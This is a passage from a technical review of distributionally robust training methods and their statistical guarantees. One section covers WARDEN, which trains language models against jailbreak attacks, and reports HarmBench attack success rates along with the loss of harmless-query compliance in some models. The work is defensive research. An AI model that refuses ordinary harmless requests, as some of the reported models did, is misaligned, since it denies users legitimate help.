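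Another response is to reweight losses that the model can't easily drive to zero. A network may classify all its training inputs correctly and still fail on slightly changed versions of them. A divergence ball can't produce these changed inputs, but it can reweight their losses once an attack has perturbed each example.

### WARDEN: reweighting attacks on language models

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind called WARDEN, which trains language models to refuse harmful requests even when a prompt is worded to get around the refusal. Searching for such wordings during training takes a lot of compute, so earlier methods use gradients to find damaging perturbations of the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. They then average the resulting losses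 over the minibatch. WARDEN keeps the attack but replaces the average with a worst case over a KL ball.

The adversary has a budget ρ and also pays a small fixed penalty κ per unit of divergence, so this is one of the objectives that keep both a limit and a penalty. Its dual is the usual log-sum-exp with λ + κ in place of λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + (λ + κ) log E[exp(ℓ/(λ + κ))]

Here ℓ is the loss on the perturbed prompt and E is the average over the minibatch. The penalty κ prevents division by zero when λ = 0. Many of the experiments use ρ = 0.1, which by the small-ball formula lets the adversary raise the average loss by up to about 0.45 standard deviations.

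Zhang and colleagues set λ in two ways. The learned version starts at λ = 5 and takes a small gradient step on λ with each model update. The optimised version solves for the best λ on every minibatch. If the divergence of the adversary's reweighting is below ρ at λ = 0, the limit doesn't bind and λ stays at 0. Otherwise, a bisection search finds the λ at which the divergence equals ρ.

They added WARDEN to three existing methods. CAT trains on attacks together with harmless requests, which discourage the model from refusing everything. CAPO trains the model to prefer a safe response to a harmful one, without separate harmless data. MixAT trains on attacks on the text as well as on the embeddings. The tests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful behaviours for evaluating language models, and covered direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two types of automated attack. Each cell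 in the table gives the average attack success rate over these four categories, followed by the score on a set of harmless queries.

| Model and base method | Plain average | Learned λ | Optimised λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62%, 97.5% | 19.75%, 55% | 12.13%, 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12%, 97.5% | 38.63%, 95% | 20.63%, 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00%, 100% | 5.62%, 95% | 5.75%, 95% |
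| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0%, 85% | 0.25%, 97.5% | 0.125%, 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25%, 100% | 0%, 65% | 4.50%, 100% |

The clearest improvement is on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where the attack success rate fell by more than half and the harmless score hardly changed. On Zephyr-7B the success rate fell from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the model also went from handling nearly all harmless queries to fewer than half. A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more attacks, so this result is weak evidence that the model got better at telling attacks from harmless queries. The same applies to the Llama-3-8B version whose attack success rate reached 0%, since its harmless score fell to 65%. Where the base method already resisted every attack, as CAPO did on Llama-2-7B, reweighting could not improve safety further.

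The tests used only 40 harmful behaviours and 40 harmless queries. A single behaviour changes the success rate of direct requests by 2.5 points. Retraining seems to change the success rate by about as much as some of the reported gains. For CAT on Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 1.25% for the publicly released model and 6.25% for the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained from public code. The large drop on Mistral-7B is harder to attribute to chance, because it appears in all four categories. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned ρ, κ and the treatment of λ for each model, and a plain average has no such settings to tune.

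The choice of λ made a large difference. For Mistral-7B with CAPO, one comparison gave attack success rates of about 20.6% with λ optimised, 36.9% with λ learned and 53.6% with λ fixed at 5. The plain average gave 44.12%, so reweighting with a poorly chosen penalty did worse than no reweighting. The optimised λ soon fell well below the learned one, which made the weights more uneven. More uneven weights didn't always help, though, as the attack success rate was lowest near ρ = 0.1 and rose again for larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise to too much weight on a few examples. They also caution that emphasising the hardest attacks seen in training does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

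### Preference training

Robust training is also used when language models learn from human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Later users may have different preferences. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, build on work from 2025 that guards against this with Wasserstein, KL and total variation balls. They train the model by regression on the difference in reward between two answers. A Wasserstein ball then leads to a gradient penalty, a KL ball to weights on the examples, and a χ² ball to a search over one number. For linear rewards and sufficiently varied data, they prove that the squared error in estimating d parameters from n comparisons falls as d/n, where earlier robust methods had guarantees of only √(d/n). Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally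 Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, divide each generated answer into up to eight stretches and reweight those within a minibatch. The model writes new answers at each step, so it can't memorise a fixed set. Compared with the same method without reweighting, they report a gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, though training took 16% to 17% longer. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the KL version raised accuracy from 37.84% to 40.54%, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning also reached 40.54%. On HumanEval, another programming test, the KL version lowered accuracy from 87.80% to 85.37%, while the χ² version raised it to 88.41%.

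## What is gained by combining the two distances?

A Wasserstein ball describes inputs that someone has moved, while a divergence ball describes sampling error and changes in how often each kind of input occurs. A model that learns from a finite sample and then faces attacks is exposed to both sampling error and moved inputs, so several groups have built uncertainty sets that combine a transport cost with a divergence. Some of these sets let the adversary reweight examples as well as move them. On image classifiers, this has typically raised accuracy under attack by one or two percentage points, much less than the gain from stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time. Other sets use the divergence only to smooth the adversary's moves, which can make training easier to compute but doesn't address sampling error.

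The earlier classifier with three examples and threshold t = 0 shows how the two problems compound. Reweighting alone does not raise the error rate, but moving example B within a Wasserstein radius of 0.067 raises it to 0.333. If the adversary can also reweight with a KL budget of 0.231, it doubles B's weight and raises the error rate to 0.667.

### Moving the examples, then reweighting them

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a set of this kind, which they call statistically robust Wasserstein DRO (SR-WDRO). The adversary moves the data to form a distribution M and then reweights M to form Q:

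U = {Q : some M satisfies W_p(P̂, M) ≤ r and KL(M, Q) ≤ ρ}

Here W_p is the Wasserstein distance of order p. The radius r covers the attack and the budget ρ covers sampling error.

The KL term is KL(M, Q), where M is the moved data and Q is the adversary's distribution. This is the reverse of the order used for KL balls so far. It is used because the probability that N draws from Q look like M is roughly exp(−N·KL(M, Q)), so a small KL(M, Q) means that Q could plausibly have produced M. As with any reverse-KL ball, the adversary can also put some probability on new points, here up to 1 − exp(−ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the default in the experiments, that is 9.5%.

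The dual has a multiplier β for the KL budget, in addition to λ and η:

V = inf over λ, β ≥ 0 and η of λrᵖ + ρβ + η − β + E_P̂[sup over z of β log(β/(η − ℓ(z))) − λc(z, z₀)]

where η must be at least the largest possible loss. Fixing λ and β and leaving out λrᵖ + ρβ gives the penalised form. The maximisation over z resembles the robust surrogate loss, but a logarithmic term replaces ℓ(z) and grows more steeply as the loss approaches η. An adversary who can reweight afterwards gains more from raising a loss that is already large.

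The weight of each moved example is proportional to 1/(η − ℓ). For the earlier losses 0, 0, 0 and 4, setting η = 8 gives the fourth example twice the weight of each of the others and uses a budget of 0.050. The reversed order allows a single example to take more of the weight than the usual order does, about 12% compared with about 7% in a minibatch of 128 with a budget of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues consider the exact problem intractable for neural networks, so they approximate it in two steps. They first perturb each image with the soft attack of Bui and colleagues, described earlier, and then find the worst-case weights on the perturbed images within the minibatch. All the weight stays on these images, so the training adversary never uses the new points that the set allows.

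Bennouna and Van Parys had already combined KL with a different measure of movement, the Lévy-Prokhorov metric. In the version used for training networks, every example may move freely up to a fixed distance, and only a limited share of the mass may move further. Liu and colleagues explain that if the training data is uncorrupted, this amounts to pointwise adversarial training with KL reweighting. The resulting method is called holistic robust (HR) training.

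### Robust overfitting

SR-WDRO is meant to reduce robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this in 2020 for pointwise adversarial training. The decline usually starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Liu and colleagues found the same decline with the soft attack.

They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. The next table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs. The last two columns show accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with radius 8/255, the radius also used in training.

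| Training attack | Reweighting | No attack | Under attack, best epoch | Under attack, last epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | None | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| Pointwise | KL (HR) | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% |
| Soft | None | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| Soft | KL (SR-WDRO) | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |

With either attack, reweighting raised the last-epoch accuracy by about 2 points and lowered the best-epoch accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points. SR-WDRO therefore reduces the decline from best to last epoch partly by reaching a lower peak. If the network is saved at its best epoch, ordinary adversarial training is more accurate, at 52.91%, than SR-WDRO at any epoch. The best-epoch figures for all four methods are slightly too high because the best epoch was chosen using the test images.

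SR-WDRO showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 and on a larger network. Its last-epoch accuracy was 1.0 and 2.3 points higher, respectively, than that of the soft attack alone, but its best-epoch accuracy was again lower than that of ordinary adversarial training, by 0.4 and 1.8 points. HR did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training in the last epoch of both tests, so reweighting doesn't reliably help even at the end of training.

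Under AutoAttack, the stronger combination of attacks, SR-WDRO kept 44.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, compared with 42.81% for the soft attack alone and 41.62% for pointwise training. Liu and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for the best epochs, which would show whether the method helps when training stops early.

### Testing the guarantee on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues also prove that the expected loss under the true distribution is at most the worst case over their set, for every θ at once, with probability at least

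1 − exp(−ρN)·(4/δ)ᵐ

Here δ = (r/(diameter + 1))ᵖ, where the diameter is the largest distance between two possible examples, and m is the covering number, the fewest balls of radius δ that cover every possible example. The bound on the probability of failure is below 1 only if

ρ > m·log(4/δ)/N

They acknowledge that this condition may seem strong, because m can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. But they argue it is more practical than it looks, because the data vary in far fewer directions than there are pixels. They cite an estimate of about 26 directions for CIFAR-10.

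The experiments used p = 1, r = 8/255 and ρ = 0.1, and CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, the diameter for images alone is 1, so δ = 4/255 and log(4/δ) = log 255 ≈ 5.54. The condition becomes m < 5,000/5.54 ≈ 900, so fewer than about 900 balls would have to cover all possible images.

A 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is a rough model of 26 directions. Covering it takes 32 balls along each side, or 32²⁶ ≈ 10³⁹ in total, so the guarantee would need about 10⁴¹ training images. Even if two balls along each side were enough, covering the cube would take 67 million balls, and the guarantee would need 3.7 billion images.

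The training images alone rule out a covering number of 900. One ball can contain two images only if they differ by at most 8/255 at every pixel. Apart from near-duplicates, photographs aren't that similar, so covering the training set takes nearly 50,000 balls. With m = N, the condition is ρ > 5.54, whatever the sample size. But at ρ = 5.54 the adversary can put 99.6% of the probability on the worst possible input, so the guarantee is barely stronger than the fact that the expected loss can't exceed the largest possible loss. The budget in the experiments was more than 50 times smaller, and raising it from 0 to 0.2 already lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.8% to 80.4%.

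Two further details weaken the link between the theorem and the trained networks. First, the method prevents label changes by adding a very large constant to the distance between different labels. That constant counts towards the diameter, so the true δ is much smaller than 4/255. Second, the theorem bounds the test loss by the worst case over the full set, including new points, whereas training minimises a worst case over reweighted minibatches. The theorem doesn't explain the measured improvement in last-epoch accuracy, though that improvement may still be real.

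### One budget for moving and reweighting

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, give the adversary a single budget to divide between moving and reweighting. Their method, ARMOR, measures the discrepancy between P̂ and Q by the cheapest combination of the two:

min over M of D(M, P̂) + k·C(M, Q)

The adversary first reweights the examples in P̂ to form M, and the divergence D measures this change. It then moves the examples in M to form Q, at a transport cost C. The factor k sets how much a unit of transport cost counts against the budget, relative to a unit of divergence. When k is very large, the adversary can only reweight examples. When k is very small and the budget shrinks in proportion to it, the adversary can only move them.

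For a φ-divergence, the dual is the one for a divergence ball with the robust surrogate loss in place of the ordinary loss. For KL it is

V = inf over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P̂[exp(S(z₀)/λ)], where S(z₀) = sup over z of ℓ(z) − λk·c(z, z₀)

The same λ appears in both places because both activities draw on one budget. Leaving out λρ and fixing λ gives the penalised form.

For the three-example classifier with t = 0, k = 1 and a budget of 0.159, the best λ is about 1.12. The adversary uses 0.059 of the budget to raise B's weight from 1/3 to 1/2, and the remaining 0.1 to move B to the threshold. The worst-case error rate is 0.5, compared with 0.426 if the adversary used the whole budget to move examples and 0 if it used the whole budget to reweight them.

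The adversary gives B more weight even though the model classifies B correctly, because moving B has a low transport cost. But the extra weight raises that cost, because there is more mass to move. In SR-WDRO, the adversary moves B before adding weight, so the added weight does not increase the transport cost.

Birrell and Ebrahimi tested several versions of ARMOR on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a multi-step PGD attack and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Ordinary PGD training gave 97.10% accuracy under PGD and 97.26% under FGSM. The KL version of ARMOR, trained on both perturbed and unaltered images, gave 98.11% and 98.23%. Some of this gain may come from the unaltered images, because the comparison doesn't include PGD training on the same mixture. A version using another divergence from the Cressie-Read family, trained only on perturbed images, reached 97.31% under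 PGD, 0.21 points above ordinary PGD training. Adding unaltered images raised this to 98.05%.

On the 225 digits that some but not all of three methods classified correctly under attack, that version was right 88% of the time and PGD training 44%. This is the same gain of about one point, and it looks larger because it is measured only on the digits where the methods disagree.

**Colour photographs.** The following table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The "soft" column is for the method of Bui and colleagues.

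| Training loss | Standard | Soft | ARMOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 42.5% | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-100, ARMOR scored 1.7 to 2.1 points higher than the soft versions. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower than theirs in five of the six comparisons, by up to 3.6 points.

These tests provide little evidence about dividing a budget between moving and reweighting. In the TRADES and MART rows, ARMOR keeps the usual hard limit on each image, so moving uses none of the budget and the adversary uses all of it on reweighting, as in the WARDEN method for language models. Only the PGD row uses a cost function that allows a trade-off, and its gain was 0.2 points.

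### A better set, or more tuning?

Combined sets have more settings to tune than either ball alone. Birrell and Ebrahimi tune both k and the budget, and they note that this approximately covers the two original balls as special cases. A thorough search should therefore find a combined set that performs at least about as well as either ball on the data used for tuning, even if combining the distances has no real advantage.

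Differences between training runs are another problem. Birrell and Ebrahimi took most of their baseline figures from Bui and colleagues rather than retraining the networks. The exception was soft PGD training, which reached 48.4% in their own run, whereas Bui and colleagues had reported 44.8%. That 3.6-point difference, for nominally the same method, is larger than any of ARMOR's gains over a soft version.

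The evidence from Liu and colleagues is better controlled, because SR-WDRO and the soft baseline use the same attack and each result is an average of three runs. The last-epoch gain of 2 points on CIFAR-10 is several times the variation between runs, so reweighting probably caused it. But pointwise training with a larger radius can achieve as much at the last epoch. Raising its radius from 8/255 to 12/255 increased accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 41.62% to 44.48%, slightly above SR-WDRO's 44.06% with the smaller radius. This lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 5 points, compared with 1.5 for SR-WDRO. When both methods were trained at 12/255, SR-WDRO was 2.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack but 3.2 points less accurate on unaltered images.

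So reweighting can make the network from the last epoch more robust, but these experiments don't show that a combined set produces a better network than early stopping and a well-chosen radius. They also don't test the changes in frequency that motivate a divergence ball, because they all attack each test image within a fixed limit and then average over the usual mix of images. A more relevant test would also change that mix, for instance by making the most vulnerable classes more common.

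### Averaging over random perturbations

A divergence can also act on the transport plan instead of on the weights of the examples. Sinkhorn DRO, which Wang, Gao and Xie proposed in 2021, adds an entropy term to the transport cost. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, define the Sinkhorn discrepancy as the minimum over couplings π of

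E_π[c(z, z₀)] + ε·KL(π, P̂ × ν)

where ν is a reference distribution over possible inputs and P̂ × ν is the plan that sends every example to a random draw from ν. The uncertainty set contains every Q whose discrepancy from P̂ is at most ρ. If ν has a density, any plan that sends an example to a single point has infinite cost, so the adversary has to spread each example out.

The cheapest plan adds random noise to each example, with a density proportional to exp(−c(z, z₀)/ε) relative to ν. For squared distance, this is approximately Gaussian noise with variance ε/2 in each direction, if ν is uniform over a large region. The noise plan has a cost of its own. If ρ is below that cost, the set is empty, and if the two are equal, it contains only the noisy version of the sample. Let ρ̄ be the rest of the budget. The adversary can use it to shift each example's noise towards damaging inputs, and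 the dual is

V = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λρ̄ + E_P̂[λε log E_noise[exp(ℓ(z)/(λε))]]

The inner expectation is over noisy copies z of one example. A log-average over these copies replaces the maximisation over z, so an algorithm can sample perturbations instead of searching for the worst one. The logarithm is inside the average over examples, so each example keeps its weight of 1/N. ARMOR reweights the examples because its logarithm is outside that average.

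For a linear loss with squared-distance cost and Gaussian noise, the log-average equals the robust surrogate loss for every ε. For the loss z² and λ = 11, the log-average is larger than the surrogate by about 0.52ε, of which 0.5ε is the amount the noise adds to the average loss.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, apply the same idea to pointwise adversarial training. The adversary still can't move any example further than r, but it also pays λ per unit of φ-divergence between its transport plan and one that spreads each example uniformly over the ball of radius r around it. The penalised dual is

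E_P̂[inf over η of η + λE_ball[φ*((ℓ(z) − η)/λ)]]

where the inner expectation is over uniform draws from the ball. For KL, the term for each example is λ log E_ball[exp(ℓ(z)/λ)]. With a cap of 1/α on the density ratio, it is the average loss over the worst share α of the perturbations. As λ falls to zero, the KL version approaches the pointwise worst case, but the cap version doesn't, because the adversary can never concentrate on a single point.

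For small r and λ, the result depends on their ratio. If r is much larger than λ, the penalty is approximately r times the average gradient norm, as in pointwise training. If r is much smaller than λ, it is approximately

(r²/(2λφ″(1))) × average over examples of Var(⟨∇ℓ, b⟩)

where b is a random point in the ball of radius 1. For example, suppose the loss has slope 1 in one dimension and r = 0.1, so that the worst increase is 0.1. The KL version gives an increase of 0.095 at λ = 0.001, 0.070 at λ = 0.01 and 0.016 at λ = 0.1.

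**Random draws are poor attacks on images.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the loss is linear and equally sensitive to all of them. A typical uniform random perturbation changes the loss by only about 1/96 of the largest possible increase, because the pixels' effects mostly cancel. For the KL version to reach 70% of the largest increase, λ has to be about 1/30,000 of that increase, and the log-average then depends on perturbations that random sampling would practically never find. A larger λ makes sampling easier but the adversary much weaker.

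Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithms come within a tolerance τ of the optimum after about 1/τ² samples if the loss is convex in θ. For non-convex losses, the KL version finds an approximate stationary point after about 1/τ⁴ samples. These rates omit constants, which can matter a lot when λ is small.

### Moving weights as well as points

Blanchet and colleagues show that the divergence ball, which limits density ratios, and the Wasserstein ball, which limits distances, can both be written as transport problems if each example is paired with a weight. An example starts as (z₀, 1), and the adversary moves it to (z, w), where w is its new relative weight. The adversary maximises the average of wℓ(z) while keeping the average transport cost within the budget. The weights must average 1 so that the probabilities still sum to one.

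The choice of cost determines the uncertainty set:

| Uncertainty set | Cost of moving (z₀, 1) to (z, w) | Weights average 1 over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence ball | φ(w) if z = z₀, otherwise infinite | all examples |
| Wasserstein ball | c(z, z₀) if w = 1, otherwise infinite | all examples |
| ARMOR | φ(w) + w·k·c(z, z₀) | all examples |
| Sinkhorn | starts from noisy copies; ε(w log w − w + 1) if the copy stays in place, otherwise infinite | the copies of each example |

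A divergence that allows mass on new points needs one extra starting point with zero initial weight, placed at the input with the largest loss.

The last column shows why the duals differ. A single condition on all the weights requires a single multiplier η, as in the dual for a divergence ball. Sinkhorn DRO has a separate condition, and therefore a separate multiplier, for each example, so its logarithm is inside the average over examples.

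Blanchet and colleagues prove duality for the general problem when the possible points and weights form a closed and bounded set. Duality also holds for any finite sample. They conjecture that it can fail for continuous reference distributions on unbounded spaces, because the problem then has infinitely many conditions, one for each starting point.

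## How large should the ball be, and what does it guarantee?

A ball around the sample can allow for sampling error or for a change after training. Sampling error is the gap between the sample and the distribution P that produced it. More data narrows that gap, so a ball meant to cover it should shrink as N grows. A ball meant to cover a later change, such as an attack or a new population of users, should keep its size, because an attacker who can alter every pixel by 8/255 can do so however many photographs the training set contains. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) sorts earlier statistical work on Wasserstein balls by the same distinction.

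For sampling error, the radius can be derived from theory, but its size depends on what the ball must guarantee. A Wasserstein ball has to be very large to contain P when the examples have many dimensions, but a ball can be small if its worst-case expected loss only has to exceed the true expected loss.

### A valid bound from a ball that misses the truth

A KL ball around a finite sample can't contain a distribution with a density, but it can still give a valid bound on the expected loss, which is a single number. Each reweighting of the sample in the ball gives an expected loss, and the bound holds if the true expected loss lies within the range of these values.

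For a fixed model, let Δ be the gap between its true expected loss and its average loss on a sample of N points. Reweighting the sample within a χ² ball of radius ρ can shift the average loss by up to √(ρ·Var), where Var is the variance of the loss, so closing the gap requires a radius of Δ²/Var. By the central limit theorem, Δ is approximately normal with variance Var/N, so the required radius is about Z²/N, where Z is a standard normal variable. Since Z² is below 3.84 with probability 95%, a χ² ball with ρ = 3.84/N contains a reweighting whose average loss equals the true expected loss about 95% of the time. For a general smooth φ, the corresponding radius is 1.92·φ″(1)/N, which is 1.92/N for KL.

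This is the method of empirical likelihood, which Owen introduced in 1988 using the reverse divergence KL(P̂, Q). Kuhn and colleagues set the budget for that divergence to the full quantile divided by N, which is 3.84/N at the 95% level. With their definition of the divergence, this is twice the budget needed for 95% coverage, and the actual coverage is about 99.4%.

Empirical likelihood intervals can be asymmetric, which suits bounded losses. Suppose a model makes 4 errors on 100 test examples. The normal approximation gives an interval of 0.2% to 7.8% for its error rate. The reverse-KL ball with ρ = 0.0192 gives 1.3% to 9.0%, and its interval can never include negative error rates.

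With N = 50,000, the KL budget is 0.000038, and the upper end of the interval is only 0.0088 standard deviations above the average loss. SR-WDRO, one of the combined methods described earlier, used a budget of 0.1 with the same number of images, which is about 2,600 times the budget needed to account for sampling error with a fixed model.

Training complicates this because it uses the same sample to choose the model. Kuhn and colleagues report that Lam (2019) extended the result to the lowest expected loss achievable by any θ. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of min over θ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] for Q in the ball. Under regularity conditions, the budget is the same as for a fixed model, because small errors in θ barely change the expected loss near a smooth optimum. Duchi and colleagues generalised the result to other smooth divergences.

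These results don't help with a network that fits its training data exactly, because the interval has zero width. The fixed-model result still applies if the engineer evaluates the trained network on examples not used in training.

### Wasserstein balls that contain the truth

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set a stricter requirement, that the ball contain P itself with high probability. When it does, the worst-case loss is at least the true expected loss for every θ at once, including the θ that training selects. They took the radius from Fournier and Guillin's theorem on how quickly the sample approaches P in Wasserstein distance, and let the radius shrink slowly enough that the probabilities of missing P have a finite sum over all sample sizes. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one, P is then outside the ball for only finitely many sample sizes. The optimal worst-case loss therefore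 converges from above to the lowest true expected loss.

The drawback is that in d dimensions, with d at least 3, the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d). The table compares this with N^(−1/2) for 50,000 examples, leaving out constants. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the middle row uses the earlier estimate that such images vary in about 26 directions.

| Rate | Value at N = 50,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
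| --- | --- | --- |
| N^(−1/3072) | 0.9965 | about 10⁹²⁵ times as much |
| N^(−1/26) | 0.66 | 67 million times as much |
| N^(−1/2) | 0.0045 | 4 times as much |

A volume argument explains the slow rate. Suppose the images are pure noise, with each pixel value uniform between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest change to any pixel. The images within distance s of one training image fill at most a fraction (2s)³⁰⁷² of the space. For the regions around 50,000 training images to cover 1% of the space, s must be about 0.497. At least 99% of new noise images are therefore further than 0.497 from every training image, and the Wasserstein distance between P and the sample is at least 0.49. That is about sixteen times the usual attack radius of 8/255. Photographs are much less spread out than noise, but the table shows that the rate is still slow with 26 directions.

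### Why a much smaller radius can be enough

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two distributions is the most that the expected value of a function with slope at most 1 can differ between them. One such function is the distance to the nearest training image, which averages zero on the sample and at least 0.49 on new noise images. If a ball contains P, its guarantee has to cover losses like this one. A model that memorises its training set could have such a loss, but a model with few parameters can't.

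For one fixed, smooth loss, the radius follows from the gradient penalty in an earlier section. The ball adds about rG to the average loss, where G is the root mean square of the gradient norms, and the sampling error is rarely more than 1.96 standard errors. A radius of r = 1.96σ/(G√N) is therefore enough, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. With σ = 1, G = 2 and N = 50,000, r is 0.0044. The dimension matters only through its effect on σ and G.

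Blanchet, Kang and Murthy developed this idea for estimating parameters. Their Wasserstein profile function is the least transport cost of moving the sample so that it satisfies a condition known to hold under P, for instance that the true parameters are optimal. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the transport version of the divergence calculation above. The resulting confidence bounds shrink as N^(−1/2).

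For the noise images, a radius of about 0.005 is enough for a linear loss, whereas a ball that contains P needs a radius of at least 0.49. With a linear loss, the ball only has to contain a shifted copy of the sample with the right mean. Each pixel's sample mean is off by about 0.0013, and the largest of the 3,072 errors is typically about 3.7 times that, so a radius of about 0.005 allows a shift that corrects them all. The largest error grows only as √(log d), which is why the radius for robust regression in an earlier section was proportional to √(log d/N).

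Gao (2023) and Le and Malick also obtained guarantees with a radius of order N^(−1/2), for finite samples and more general losses. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the data, but the constants still depend on the complexity of the model, measured by how varied the losses of the candidate models are.

Kuhn and colleagues report that Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) found three kinds of behaviour in large samples. If the radius shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the ball's effect is negligible compared with sampling noise. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the ball acts as a regulariser whose effect is about the same size as the noise. If it shrinks more slowly, the ball's effect dominates the noise. In three or more dimensions, a ball large enough to contain P shrinks this slowly, so its solutions mostly reflect the ball's shape. For divergences, the matching critical budget ρ is of order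 1/N, because the worst case rises with √ρ.

### How much data a fixed ball needs

When the ball represents a lasting shift or attack, it should ideally be centred on P. Training instead uses a ball of the same size centred on the sample, so the statistical question is how close the worst cases over the two balls are. Three papers from 2026 address this.

**Divergence balls.** Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, counts the examples needed to estimate the worst case of one fixed loss with values between −B and B. To be within ε with high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it takes about

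- B²/(αε²) examples for conditional value-at-risk
- (B/ε)² for χ², at a fixed budget
- (B/ε)^(k/(k−1)) for a Cressie-Read divergence with power k between 1 and 2
- B²·exp(4ρB/ε)/ε² for KL

These counts hold for every P. Li proves lower bounds with the same dependence on ε, except that the constant in the exponent differs for KL. For total variation, Hellinger distance and reverse KL, no number of examples is enough for every P.

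The difference comes from rare events. Suppose the loss is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The table gives the worst-case expected loss at a budget of 0.1.

| Probability p | Total variation | KL | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 0.11 | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.10 | 0.0047 | 0.0000003 |

If p is exactly zero, all three worst cases are zero, because the adversary can only reweight outcomes that P produces. A sample with no bad outcomes can't distinguish p = 0 from p = 10⁻¹². Under χ² the difference hardly matters. Under total variation it changes the answer by 0.1, however small p is, because φ(s)/s stays bounded and the ball still allows extreme density ratios. KL is in between, with a change of about 0.0047. Estimating an ordinary mean to that accuracy takes roughly 45,000 examples, but under KL the same accuracy can depend on an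 event that appears about once in a trillion.

Li points out that the difficulty for total variation goes away if the adversary may also put mass on new points. The worst case then includes the bad outcome whether or not P ever produces it. The results don't yet cover training, since Li leaves the minimisation over θ to future work.

Birrell and Shen's guarantees for transport balls cover training. They assume that the losses lie between 0 and β and change at a limited rate as the input moves, that finite transport costs have an upper limit, and that the set of candidate models isn't too complex. The costs they allow include the hard pointwise limit and softer versions that penalise moves beyond it. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2ε²N/β²), the lowest worst-case loss for the ball around the sample exceeds the lowest for the ball around P by less than 2D_N + ε, and the same holds in the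 other direction. The model trained on the sample is also nearly the best for the ball around P. The complexity term D_N falls as N^(−1/2) and doesn't depend on the radius r. One earlier bound had a factor of r^(−(p−1)), which becomes large at the small radii used in adversarial training.

The bound's rate is more informative than its value. In one worked case, the model's k parameters lie in a unit ball, and the loss is between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the parameters. The bound then includes the term 48√(2k/N). With N = 50,000, this term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, once k reaches 11.

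Birrell and Shen also give the first such guarantee for sets like ARMOR's, in which a single budget covers both moving and reweighting. The guarantee applies only to classification, and for KL its error terms fall as √(log N/N). Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because a few examples can carry much of the weight. For KL, the proof has to allow density ratios of more than e^M/p, where p is the probability of the rarest class and M is the largest finite transport cost. With ten equally common classes and M = 1, e^M/p is about 27, and the margin ε needed for a given confidence grows by at least that factor.

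Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, let the learner choose any classifier instead of one from a limited family. The transport cost is smooth, such as distance raised to a power greater than 1, and the loss is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. They show that the extra loss from training on the sample is at most a constant times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the sample and P, so the rate is again N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. Birrell and Shen's faster rate depends on limiting the set of models.

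Kim and Kwon also prove two central limit theorems, which could eventually support confidence intervals for the robust loss. In the first, √N times the sample's optimal robust loss becomes normally distributed around its own average. That average can be below the true value but not above it, because each sample gets the classifier that suits it best. The second theorem is centred on the true value, but it requires adding random noise to the inputs in both the sample and P. Both theorems require the dual of the adversary's problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes if each has a density and a connected region of possible inputs, and if the adversary leaves part of at least one class unmatched with the other.

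The theorems exclude the hard pointwise limit because an arbitrarily small error in the data can halve the robust loss there. Suppose three equally likely classes each consist of one point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, and the attack radius is 1. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, where the classifier can only guess, so the robust loss is 2/3. If the third point is at (−1.001, 0) instead, the adversary can't make it meet either of the others, and the robust loss falls to 1/3.

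### Setting the radius for a real shift

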